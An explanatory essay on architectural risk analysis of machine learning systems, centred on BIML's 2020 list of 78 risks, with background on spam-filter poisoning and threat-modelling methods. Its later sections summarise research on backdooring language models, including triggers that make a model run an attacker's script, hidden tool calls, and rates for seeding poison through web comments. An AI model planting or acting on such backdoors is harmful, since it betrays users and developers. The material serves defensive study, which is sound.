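# Architectural Risk Analysis of Whole Machine Learning Systems Around 2020

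## Machine learning security and software security before 2020

Architectural risk analysis (ARA) is a review of a system's design, component by component and then as a whole, to find risks before or while engineers build the system. It comes from software security, the branch of engineering that tries to keep programs working under attack. In January 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia, applied it to machine learning. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components and lists 78 risks, now known as the BIML-78.

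That list draws on two literatures. The first dates back to the mid-2000s and classified attacks on learning systems. The second is a decade older and came from software engineers who had concluded that looking for individual attacks was a poor way to make software secure.

### A spam filter and how to attack it

A machine learning system gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tested its attacks on one such system, the email filter SpamBayes. The filter's training data are messages that people have already marked as spam or as legitimate mail, which spam researchers call ham. Training gives every word in these messages a score, roughly the probability that a message containing the word is spam, and the table of scores is the model. When a new message arrives, the filter combines the scores of its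 words into one number, treating the words as independent, and compares that number with two thresholds to choose between spam, ham and unsure. Using a finished model on new data in this way is called inference.

Engineers evaluate a spam filter by running it on labelled mail held back from training and counting its mistakes. A SpamBayes filter trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, classified 97% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam correctly, and marked most of the remaining spam as unsure. Those percentages predict future performance only if future mail resembles the training mail. This assumption is called stationarity, and an attacker can break it.

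Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Barreno and colleagues poisoned the SpamBayes spam filter with a dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks these messages as spam, and the filter trains on them. It learns to associate the ordinary words with spam and starts to misclassify legitimate mail. In one test, the attack messages contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. About ten of them in a training inbox of a thousand reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter labelled correctly from 97% to 47%. An idealised attack using every possible word reduced it to 4.6%. Spammers benefit because people whose real mail keeps vanishing will switch the filter off.

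An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often slightly, to make a trained model give a wrong output without interfering with its training. Spammers were doing this before the term existed, by padding their advertisements with words that filters associate with legitimate email. In The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*, BIML co-founder Gary McGraw gave the best-known visual example, in which tape in the right places on a stop sign made an autonomous vehicle's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

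Extraction attacks take secret information out of a system. The word scores in a spam filter reflect its owner's mail, so anyone who can work out how the filter treats certain words learns something about what the owner receives and from whom. Attackers can also steal the model itself. Papernot (2018) explained in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* how this theft enables other attacks. The attacker sends chosen queries to a model, records the answers and uses them to build a substitute. Adversarial examples that fool the substitute will often fool the original too, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

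### Three axes for sorting attacks

An attack taxonomy sorts such attacks by their features. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley proposed an early taxonomy with three axes, which they refined in the 2010 paper.

- Influence. A *causative* attack changes the training through the training data. An *exploratory* attack works on the finished model, by sending it chosen inputs and perhaps watching the answers.
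- Security violation. An attack on *integrity* gets harmful input past the system. An attack on *availability* makes the system block so much legitimate input that nobody can use it. (In the 2006 version, availability covered a flood of errors of either kind.)
- Specificity. A *targeted* attack aims at one input or a few, an *indiscriminate* one at a broad class. This is a spectrum more than a pair of boxes.

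The dictionary attack is causative because it works through training. It violates availability because it causes the loss of legitimate mail, and it is indiscriminate because it does not target particular messages. Barreno and colleagues call the targeted version a focused attack, in which the attacker guesses the words of one expected message, such as an order to a competitor, and gets the filter to block it. In a causative attack on integrity, the attacker sends harmless mail that shares its vocabulary with a coming advertisement, so that the filter learns to let the advertisement through. In their example, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which a filter that only counts single words cannot distinguish from the original.

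The axes also define the terms of a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender picks a learning procedure $H$, which turns a training set $X$ into a model $f = H(X)$. The attacker picks how to generate the messages $E$ that the model will face. The defender's loss is the sum of a cost $C(x, f(x), y)$ over every message $x$ in $E$, where $y$ is the message's true label. In an exploratory attack the attacker controls only how $E is generated, while in a causative attack the attacker also influences $X$, and therefore $f$. The other two axes affect $C$, which is high for missed spam in an integrity attack and for blocked ham in an availability attack. In a targeted attack, the high costs are concentrated on a few messages.

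These classes made it easy to see that work on spam filters had concentrated on exploratory attacks against integrity, and Barreno and colleagues turned instead to causative attacks against availability.

Some attacks fit these axes badly. Stealing the contents of someone's mail from a filter violates neither integrity nor availability as the axes define them, and the 2010 paper discusses it only among directions for future research. The definitions also assume that the model's job is to keep out hostile input, which suits a spam filter but makes little sense for a translation program. McGraw and colleagues later complained that some of the literature blurred the distinction between securing machine learning and using it for security, and they cited Barreno's work at that point.

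The taxonomy also has no entry for the design decision that made the dictionary attack possible, letting the filter train on whatever mail arrives. The Berkeley group did warn in 2006 that causative attacks are easier against online systems, which keep learning while in use, than against offline systems, which train once and then stay frozen. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, changes this part of the design by testing each message before it enters the training data. It trains small filters with and without the message, and discards the message if including it significantly lowers accuracy. The defence caught every dictionary attack message, but only 25% of focused attack messages when the attacker knew every word of the target. It also made training roughly a hundred times slower.

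### What software security had learned

Software engineers had been through something similar. According to SAFECode, an industry association, most developers in the 1970s who received a vulnerability report fixed that one problem without checking whether it belonged to a recurring kind, a practice nicknamed "penetrate and patch". By the 1990s companies were hiring tiger teams, groups of friendly attackers who broke into a finished product so that the vendor could patch the hole they had used. In *Testing for security during development*, McGraw (1997) proposed abandoning this practice and instead analysing security-critical code during development, with techniques from software safety.

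One argument against patching was that developers can patch only the holes somebody has reported. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course, adds that patches often fix only the symptom or introduce new problems. Many users never install them. Announcing a patch also shows attackers where to look, and in ADTmag's *What to do before hackers attack your program* (2002), McGraw said that ready-made attack tools appear right after a patch comes out. Late fixes are also more expensive. In *Building Secure Software*, McGraw (2002) cited figures from the company TRW that put the cost of a fix at over $10,000 during testing or maintenance, against less than $1,500 during requirements, design or coding. Reports of vulnerabilities were also increasing. The CERT centre, which collects them, counted fewer than 500 in every year before 1999 and almost 2,500 in 2001, although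 having more people looking for holes would also raise that figure.

The 2002 article appeared alongside a rebuttal by Greg Hoglund, co-founder of a security testing company. Hoglund agreed that bad software was the underlying problem, but argued that defences around finished software will always be needed. Better development does nothing about a virus that arrives tomorrow, he argued, and no laboratory can reproduce the complexity of the environment in which a program will run. McGraw accepted that such defences are needed by people who cannot change the software they use. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about where to put the effort.

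McGraw's labels for the two sides recur in the argument over machine learning. *Application security* protects finished software from outside by filtering its input and monitoring it as it runs. *Software security* means building software so that it needs less protection. In *Software Security* (2004), McGraw traced application security to the operations staff who practised it, who run programs they did not write and cannot redesign.

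ARA also relies on a distinction between bugs and flaws. Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws*, define a bug as a problem in the implementation, such as an off-by-one array reference, and a flaw as the result of a mistake or oversight in the design. One of their examples is a program that stores a secret, or checks a permission, in software on the user's own computer. Every line of code may be correct, but the user controls the computer and can read the secret or alter the check. A reviewer looking for coding errors would miss this problem, because finding it requires knowing from the design where each part runs and who controls it. McGraw makes the same point in the book chapter *Architectural Risk Analysis* (2006), writing that nobody finds design defects "by staring at code".

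Penetration testers who ignore a system's architecture will try standard attacks. McGraw argued in 2004 that passing such a test shows very little about a system's security, although failing one is a sign of serious trouble.

On the Secure Coding mailing list in 2006, the security researcher Crispin Cowan objected that "bug" and "flaw" are synonyms, and that the real contrast was between implementation flaws and design flaws. The dispute over terms matters for McGraw's estimate that design flaws account for 50% of security problems, because that share depends heavily on where the person counting draws the line. The estimate appears in *The Role of Architectural Risk Analysis in Software Security*, a version of the 2006 chapter on InformIT's website.

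By this standard, the poisoned spam filter has a flaw. SpamBayes worked as its programmers intended, but its design lets strangers write the training data, which is a mistake for a filter that faces hostile senders.

### The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning

In January 2019 McGraw retired as vice president of security technology at the software company Synopsys and, according to The Parallax, founded BIML the same month with three associates. McGraw had earned a doctorate under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and had published on neural networks in 1989. In a 2024 interview with Rik Farrow, McGraw recalled reading recent papers to find out what had changed in thirty years, and deciding that the people who worked on deep neural networks knew nothing about security. That judgment is sweeping, given that the Berkeley group had been publishing on the problem since 2006. McGraw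 made a claim in 2019 that is easier to defend, which was that people were building machine learning systems without thinking about security, much as they had built software in the early 1990s, and that the many papers on attacks did not address the systems' design or whether anyone could fix them at all.

BIML set out three threads of research that August in an *IEEE Computer* column, *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019). The first was a taxonomy of known attacks, with six categories. The second was a hypothesis about representation, meaning how a system encodes its inputs, outputs and intermediate steps. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a good score on it guarantees nothing about inputs from elsewhere, which are the kind attackers choose. Under the heading "Wild speculation", McGraw and colleagues suspected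 that representations which discard irrelevant detail would be harder to manipulate, and they cited the limited frequency range of human hearing as a natural precedent. The third thread was an ARA of machine learning systems in general. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning*, records a recommendation of $150,000 for the same three threads.

The column also gave a reason for the third thread. In BIML's view, most earlier work either studied particular attacks on running systems or took an operations approach, securing an existing system and keeping its data intact. BIML's example was Papernot's 2018 talk, which applies to machine learning the ten principles for secure systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Papernot credited the idea to *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017), an invited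 paper initiated by Martín Abadi that used the same principles to evaluate two methods for protecting training data. BIML called Papernot's perspective operational and wrote that the paper did not go far enough into design.

The second half of that charge is more accurate than the first. "Operational" is McGraw's old objection to application security, but much of what Papernot discusses happens long before a system runs. Papernot notes that a standard classifier has exactly as many outputs as its training data has categories. A medical insurer's model whose only categories are cancer risk, diabetes risk and low risk must therefore put a patient who is merely nearsighted into one of the three, which is clearly a design flaw. Papernot also suggests that an online system test each new batch of data on a candidate model and discard the batch if performance shifts too much, and warns that a model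 can be only as secure as the computer that hosts it.

Papernot organizes the paper by principle rather than by system component, so it covers how people collect, clean and split data only where a principle applies to those steps. Papernot had said that the talk was not a comprehensive review.

Others had studied design without focusing mainly on security. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) cites a 2014 paper in which D. Sculley and colleagues complained, as software engineers, that machine learning breaks down the isolation between parts of a program, creates burdensome dependencies on data and encourages tangled code.

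BIML repeated its complaint in the January 2020 report, where McGraw and colleagues called Papernot's paper seminal and said it only began to scratch the surface. The second part of their report follows the paper's example by working through Saltzer and Schroeder's principles.

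## How an architectural risk analysis of a machine learning system is done

BIML took its method from *Architectural Risk Analysis*, chapter 5 of McGraw's 2006 book *Software Security*. At the time, experts mostly reviewed designs in their own ways, so the results depended on the reviewer and were hard to compare. Cigital, where McGraw worked, used a fixed procedure. Its analysts drew the system on one page, examined the drawing in three ways, and ranked the risks by likelihood and impact.

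### The procedure in McGraw's book

The drawing shows every major component and the connections between them. Boxes and arrows on a whiteboard are enough, but working out what to draw can take a long time. McGraw once reviewed a share-trading application that had no design specification. Only one person at the hundred-person company knew how the whole system worked, so the reviewers spent most of the first week interviewing that person and writing down the answers.

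Even a crude drawing can expose a flaw. McGraw's example is an order-processing website with four layers: the customer's computer, a web server, an application server and a database. Suppose encryption protects passwords only between the customer and the web server. The drawing shows that the passwords then travel unencrypted to the application server, so an intruder inside the company's network could read them. The designers could add a second encrypted connection or encrypt the messages themselves.

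Once the drawing is done, the analysts start with *attack resistance analysis*. They go through lists of known attacks and check whether each would work on the system. This catches familiar mistakes, such as a website that keeps track of its users through hidden fields they can edit. McGraw considered it very good at finding known problems and poor at finding new ones.

*Ambiguity analysis* is meant to find new risks. At least two analysts study the design separately, then meet and explain to each other how it works. McGraw's team came across the technique in 1998 while reviewing Java Card, a system for running small programs on smart cards, for Visa. None of the standard attacks obviously applied, so the analysts tried describing how the system was supposed to work and found that they disagreed. The security problems turned out to be where they disagreed. One such flaw let a piece of code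 share a function with a second piece, which could then share it with everyone, even if the original programmer didn't want that. McGraw admitted that the technique works best with very experienced analysts and that people learn it best as apprentices, which works against the aim of making reviews repeatable.

*Weakness analysis* covers everything the system depends on but its designers did not build, such as code libraries, networks, hardware and the compiler. The analysts write down what the design assumes about each of these and ask what happens if the assumption fails. For example, researchers found that Java's standard mechanism for calling programs on other computers failed open, granting access when something went wrong. Every system that relied on it was exposed to the same attack.

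The last step is ranking. McGraw defined risk as probability multiplied by impact, and gave a traditional calculation of it in money:

$$\text{annualised loss expectancy} = \text{loss per event} \times \text{events per year}$$

If a hole in a trading website lets outsiders make unauthorised trades, and staff catch and reverse each one at a cost of $150, a hundred such trades a year cost $15,000, which a trading company might sensibly ignore. McGraw thought most probability estimates were too rough for this kind of arithmetic and preferred to sort risks into high, medium and low.

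Analysts have to describe impact in terms that matter to the organization that runs the software, such as a broken law, lost revenue or a breached contract. McGraw's example of doing this well was a study of Diebold voting machines by Avi Rubin, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and his students. After each vote, the machine sent the voter's smart card a command to cancel itself, but a voter could program a card to ignore the command and then use it to vote again. Rubin's group also described the impact on the election. The machine kept serial numbers only for people who had decided not to vote, so officials could not separate false votes from real ones, and the whole election result would be in doubt.

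### STRIDE, Microsoft's alternative

Microsoft reviewed designs with a more mechanical method called STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. *Spoofing* is pretending to be someone else, *tampering* is changing data or code, and *repudiation* is doing something and then plausibly denying it. *Information disclosure* is leaking secrets, *denial of service* is making a system unusable, and *elevation of privilege* is gaining rights one should not have.

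As Hernan, Lambert and colleagues explained in *Threat Modeling*, the reviewers first draw a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. They add dotted lines for trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system that are trusted to different degrees. Then they go through the elements and use a table to decide which threats to consider for each one.

| Element | What it stands for | Threats to consider |
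|---|---|---|
| Process | Running code | All six |
| Data store | Files and databases | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data flow | Data moving between elements | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| External entity | People and systems outside the designers' control | Spoofing, repudiation |

One worked example involves a fictional company that collects sales figures from its salespeople's laptops. The first diagram has two processes, two data stores and three data flows on the server side, which makes 27 pairs of element and threat to check. For the flow of figures from the laptops to the server, the reviewers would ask whether somebody could alter the figures, whether a competitor could read them, and whether an attacker could block the server on the last day of a quarter. The diagram also contains a deliberate mistake. It shows figures going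 into a database but nobody reading them, because the fictional customer had not mentioned any readers. A reviewer who worked from that diagram would miss every threat involving the people who use the reports.

Microsoft wanted a method that people without security training could use. Adam Shostack, who was in charge of the process, estimated in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that most of the company's practitioners had received at most two hours of threat modelling training in recent years. He reported that the usual advice to "think like an attacker" had meant nothing to many of them. The table of threats came from an unpublished analysis of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's own products, and Shostack did not claim it would suit everybody. Typical diagrams had between 10 and 150 elements.

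In 2006, McGraw described STRIDE as a way to check a design against known attacks, and included it in the attack resistance step as one of several checklists. This description undersells STRIDE a little, because its six threat categories are much broader than a list of known attacks, and filling in its table makes reviewers look at parts of a system they would otherwise skip. But STRIDE has no equivalent of ambiguity analysis, in which analysts treat their own confusion about the design as evidence.

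The methods differ less on ranking. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) classes STRIDE per element as a "risk-last" technique, because reviewers find the threats first and prioritize them afterwards. McGraw's analysts also rank late, although they are supposed to learn about the business before they start. Shostack shared McGraw's distrust of precise numbers. Microsoft once added a scoring scheme called DREAD, and Shostack complained that it produced numbers on undefined scales and made judgement look like calculation.

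Little experimental evidence shows which way of going through a diagram is best. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 master's students analyse a home monitoring system. Some went through the diagram element by element, others went through the interactions between elements, and none used McGraw's procedure. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of their threats were correct or how quickly they found correct ones, but the experiment could not show that the two variants were equivalent.

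### BIML's generic system

An ARA normally examines one particular system. BIML instead drew a generic machine learning system, reasoning that a risk to it would almost certainly apply to any specific one. McGraw and colleagues accepted that every real design deserves its own analysis and offered theirs as a starting point.

BIML's drawing has nine components, with arrows showing how information flows between them. Four are processes, drawn as ovals: dataset assembly, the learning algorithm, evaluation and the inference algorithm. The other five are collections, drawn as rectangles: raw data in the world, datasets, inputs, the model and outputs. Dataset assembly turns raw data into a form that a computer can learn from and splits it into training, validation and test sets. The learning algorithm produces a model from the training set, and engineers evaluate it with the other two. Once the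 system is in use, the inference algorithm applies the model to new inputs and produces outputs.

BIML's drawing looks a lot like a data-flow diagram, with ovals and rectangles in place of processes and data stores. But it has no trust boundaries, and BIML organized its risks by component rather than going through the arrows one by one. A STRIDE reviewer would ask whether someone could tamper with the data along each arrow. BIML dealt with this mostly in a single entry about attackers who intercept data between components, which is part of a separate list of system-wide risks. McGraw had good reason to include such a list. He had warned in 2006 that "even the most secure components can be assembled into an insecure mess".

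Every risk has a label made up of its component, a number and a short description. The first risk to raw data is [raw:1:data confidentiality], and the first risk to the whole system is [system:1:black box discrimination]. BIML reused the labels for controls. A control for one risk has that risk's label, and general advice about raw data is labelled [raw:generic]. The labels also let BIML link entries that describe the same problem in different components. The risk that an attacker feeds misleading input to an online system appears as [data:7:online], [alg:1:online] and [inference:1:online], because the input affects the system's dataset, its learning algorithm and its behaviour in operation.

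### Google's translation system as an example

To show how the generic drawing fits a real product, BIML matched the nine components to the translation system that Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. The last column below gives the number of risks BIML counted for each component.

| Component | BIML's description of Google's system | Risks |
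|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Google's internal datasets, with Wikipedia and news sites named as sources | 13 |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Text paired by sentence across two languages, with words split into smaller pieces | 8 |
| 3. Datasets | A training set and a test set | 7 |
| 4. Learning algorithm | Two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, joined by an attention module | 11 |
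| 5. Evaluation | Training in two stages until scores on the test set are consistent | 7 |
| 6. Inputs | Sentences in the source language | 5 |
| 7. Model | Configured settings and millions of learned parameters | 5 |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The Google Translate interface | 5 |
| 9. Outputs | Sentences in the target language | 7 |

To help their translation system cope with rare words, Wu and colleagues split words into pieces. In "Jet makers feud", for example, "Jet" becomes "J" and "et", and "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". An analyst who files this step under dataset assembly will notice that the splitter was itself trained on data, which makes it a second, smaller model that an attacker might also be able to poison. The same splitter also has to process every sentence that users type in later, and translations would suffer if it split those sentences differently from the training data.

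Several other rows do not match Google's paper. Wu and colleagues mention Wikipedia and news sites as the source of 500 sentences per language pair whose translations human raters judged, not as sources of training data. Because anyone can edit Wikipedia, an analyst who trusted BIML's description might worry that attackers could use it to poison the training data, though the paper gives no evidence that the system was trained on Wikipedia.

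In the evaluation row, BIML makes a more serious mistake by attributing to Google's system a flaw it did not have. Google's engineers monitored training with BLEU, an automatic score for translation quality, calculated on a separate development set, and saved the test set for the final measurement. If they had kept training until the test score looked good, they could no longer have used that score to predict performance on new text.

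BIML also put the training procedure under evaluation and listed the network's structure in the learning algorithm row. In Google's system, the encoder turns a sentence into lists of numbers, the decoder writes the translation one piece at a time, and the attention module determines how much the decoder uses each part of the original. The learning algorithm is instead the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters to make correct translations more probable. Google used one standard method for the first 60,000 steps and a simpler one after that. Many of BIML's eleven risks for the learning algorithm, such as badly chosen learning rates, concern this procedure.

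The second stage of training in BIML's description was optional. It used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for translations that scored well. In a test on English to French, this raised the automatic BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average score from human raters, on a scale of 0 to 6, was 4.46 before and 4.44 afterwards. Google therefore left the stage out of its experiments on production data. BIML did not mention the human raters.

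The inference row shows what an analyst can miss by describing a component too loosely. Google Translate is the product that people use. The algorithm behind it is beam search, which keeps a handful of promising partial translations at each step and extends them. It ranks a candidate translation $Y$ of a sentence $X$ by the score

$$s(Y,X) = \frac{\log P(Y \mid X)}{lp(Y)} + cp(X;Y)$$

where $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the model gives the translation. The term $lp$ stops the search from favouring short translations, and $cp$ penalizes translations that leave out part of the original. Two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, control how strong these corrections are. With both at 0.2, a model in Google's tests had a BLEU score of 31.4. With both at 1, the same model scored 27.2.

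BIML warns in one of its entries, [inference:3:hyperparameters], that an attacker could secretly change such settings after engineers have finished evaluating a system. Here the warning applies to two numbers, and changing them can make translations noticeably worse without anyone touching the model. An analyst who had written only "Google Translate" in that row would probably not have thought of them.

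BIML called risk analysis based on such a mapping "a straightforward exercise", but did not do it for Google's system. The mistakes suggest that the mapping is harder than it looks, much as McGraw had found with the share-trading company. A generic list of risks is not much use until somebody knows how the particular system works.

### What BIML left out

BIML promised to "identify and rank" the risks in each component, but it gave no likelihood or impact for any of them. The numbers in the labels may be meant as a ranking, although BIML never explained the order. It picked out ten risks as the most important but did not score those either.

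BIML's analysis also lacks a business context, which a generic system could hardly have. Poisoned training data might annoy a few customers of a film recommendation service, but in a hospital it might kill a patient. To rank the settings of Google's beam search, an analyst would need to know who can change them, how soon anyone would notice bad translations, and how much those translations would harm Google or its users. BIML left such questions to the engineers of each system.

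That division of labour is reasonable, but it makes BIML's list closer to a checklist of things that could go wrong than a list of risks. By McGraw's 2006 definition, a risk has a probability and an impact, and BIML's entries have neither. McGraw had been ambivalent about checklists. He said they were powerful when experts use them but weak when beginners do, and unlikely to lead anyone to a new kind of attack.

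BIML covered the three analyses unevenly. It placed known attacks on its drawing, which corresponds to attack resistance analysis, and several entries in its list deal with borrowed models and hosted servers, which weakness analysis covers. It did not describe any ambiguity analysis. That step needs people with conflicting accounts of a particular design, so engineers who start from BIML's list still have to do it themselves.

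### Seventy-eight risks or seventy-nine

BIML counts 78 risks. Ten apply to the system as a whole, and the other 68 are divided among the nine components (13, 8, 7, 11, 7, 5, 5, 5 and 7). McGraw's slides for a February 2021 talk give the same numbers.

The January 2020 report contains 79 entries, although adding up the last number in each list gives 78. BIML printed six risks for the inference algorithm but numbered two of them 3, [inference:3:hyperparameters] and [inference:3:confidence scores], so that list ends at 5.

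The ten system-wide risks are easy to leave out of the total of 78. Shostack, who coined the name BIML-78 in a *Threat Model Thursday* review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, described them as a list in addition to the 78. Another set of BIML slides links the 78 risks to ten components, presumably with the whole system counted as the tenth.

A few cross-references in the report also have the wrong number. The entry on overfitting, where a model memorizes its training data, points to [data:6:online], but that risk is number 7. Catastrophic forgetting, where new learning overwrites old, is number 5 under evaluation but appears elsewhere as number 4. The control for dissimilar datasets is numbered 4, although the risk is number 3, and the control for hosting is numbered 3, although the risk is printed as number 4. Readers can work out what BIML meant from the descriptions in the labels, but anyone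 copying the list into a spreadsheet or issue tracker will need the whole label, because the component and number alone do not always identify a single risk.

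## Risks before deployment: data, training and evaluation

BIML's first five components cover everything that happens before deployment and account for 46 of the 78 risks. McGraw and colleagues listed the risks by component, but the same kind of damage can start in the raw data, in the code that prepares it or in the training run, so the table below sorts these risks by how they do harm. Some would fit in more than one row.

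| How the harm happens | Risks | Entries, by number within each component |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns the wrong thing by accident | 17 | raw 5–10, 13; assembly 1, 3, 5; data 5; alg 3, 5, 7, 8; eval 5, 6 |
| An attacker supplies or alters data, or a borrowed model | 14 | raw 2, 3, 11, 12; assembly 2, 6; data 1, 2, 4, 6, 7; alg 1, 11; eval 7 |
| An attacker interferes with the training procedure | 4 | assembly 7, 8; alg 4, 9 |
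| Tests give a false picture of the model | 7 | assembly 4; data 3; alg 2, 10; eval 2–4 |
| The model memorizes or gives away its training data | 4 | raw 1, 4; alg 6; eval 1 |

### Learning the wrong thing

BIML's best-known case, under [raw:9:data entanglement], is a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but detected snow instead. It comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), where the researchers deliberately created the flaw by hand-picking 20 training photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

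The case therefore shows how this kind of failure works, but the failure was set up for an experiment, not discovered in a real product. To test whether people would notice it, the researchers showed 27 people ten of the classifier's answers, including wrong answers for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations of what had driven the answers, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

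BIML's example for [raw:10:metadata] is hypothetical but easier to imagine happening by accident. Digital photos carry metadata about the camera and image size, which an engineer might include in the hope of better results. Suppose a classifier's dog pictures are all high-resolution stock photos and its cat pictures are mostly Facebook memes. The classifier can then separate the two groups by resolution alone, without learning what a cat looks like, and still do very well on test pictures from the same collection. It will fail on a high-resolution photo of a cat, and an attacker who works out why can change its answers by editing only the metadata.

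In [raw:8:looping], a model's output comes back as its own training data. For example, people may publish web pages translated by a program, and its developers may later collect those pages as examples of good translation. The program then learns to repeat its own mistakes. BIML gives Google Translate as an example, but presents the case as a rumour when listing the risk and as a fact when listing the control, and cites no source either time. BIML later gave the problem much more attention in its work on large language models, under the name recursive pollution.

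Other accidents happen during routine data preparation. Converting Spanish text to ASCII strips the accents, which turns *papá* (dad) into *papa* (potato). If a program that sorts documents by topic is trained on English text with a little Spanish mixed in, it will probably put all the Spanish documents into one topic.

None of this needs an attacker, but it belongs in a security report if, as McGraw and colleagues argued, an unreliable system cannot be secure. The metadata case supports their argument, because an attacker can fool the classifier by exploiting the same mistake that makes it unreliable. The argument is weaker for an entry like [eval:6:choking on big data], which is mostly about systems that cannot keep up with the data they receive.

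### How much poison an attacker needs

Data poisoning can happen in any of the first three components. An attacker might publish bad text where a developer will collect it, take a job labelling data, or break into the server that holds the finished dataset. In BIML's example of bad labelling, [data:6:supervisor], somebody counts every tank in a satellite photo as two. The model learns to double-count too, and it will still pass its tests if the same person labelled the test photos.

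BIML advised engineers to consider "what fraction of the training data an attacker can control and to what extent". This advice suits the spam filter that Barreno and colleagues attacked, where adding clean mail weakens the attack. Later experiments suggest that the fraction is usually the wrong measure of this risk for large language models.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Larger models normally got proportionally more training text, with the largest getting over 20 times as much as the smallest.

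The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger is called a backdoor.

The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100.

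Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier experiments had given the attacker 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length, so an engineer who assumed that an attacker needs 0.1% would have overestimated the number of documents needed by a factor of about 600.

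Gibberish is easy to teach, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous backdoor. Their poisoned documents taught models to download and run an attacker's script whenever a certain kind of file path appeared in a request. Poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, and the later training was clean.

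The largest of these models, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, it did so on 10.5%. With the poison cut to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents, so their figure of 250 can't be assumed to be enough in general. Because the total amount of text was fixed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share.

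Experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden tool call, a request that a model sends to other software. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The share still affected concealment. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor stopped depending on its trigger, which made it easy to catch.

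In one kind of attack, adding clean data helps the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from an identical model's output even when the output is unrelated to those traits. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everybody else in English.

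They suggest that the model could not learn from the poisoned lists alone whether German went with the name or with the number task, because the two always appeared together. The clean lists had the task without the name, so adding them let the model link German to the name. An engineer who tested the suspicious lists by training a model only on them would have found nothing wrong.

An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work with comments posted on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large public web crawl. They then inserted fake comments into saved copies of such pages and ran the copies through the software that developers use to prepare training data. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and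 5.5% of those got through the filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker has to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, which is a lot to do by hand but manageable with a bot.

Engineers who build on large language models should therefore start by considering how many documents an attacker could plant, and treat a large clean dataset as weak protection at best.

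### Splits, random numbers and settings

An attacker can also leave the data unchanged but manipulate how it is split into training, validation and test sets [assembly:7:adversarial partitions]. BIML compared control over this split to "mind control" and suggested that an attacker might use it to raise the error rate for one sub-category. Suppose a self-driving car company has a few hundred pictures of cyclists at night, and an attacker puts all of them in the validation set, which engineers use for tuning. The model is never trained on those pictures, and the final test contains none of them. The test score therefore looks fine, and the engineers will notice the problem only if they break down the validation errors by type of picture.

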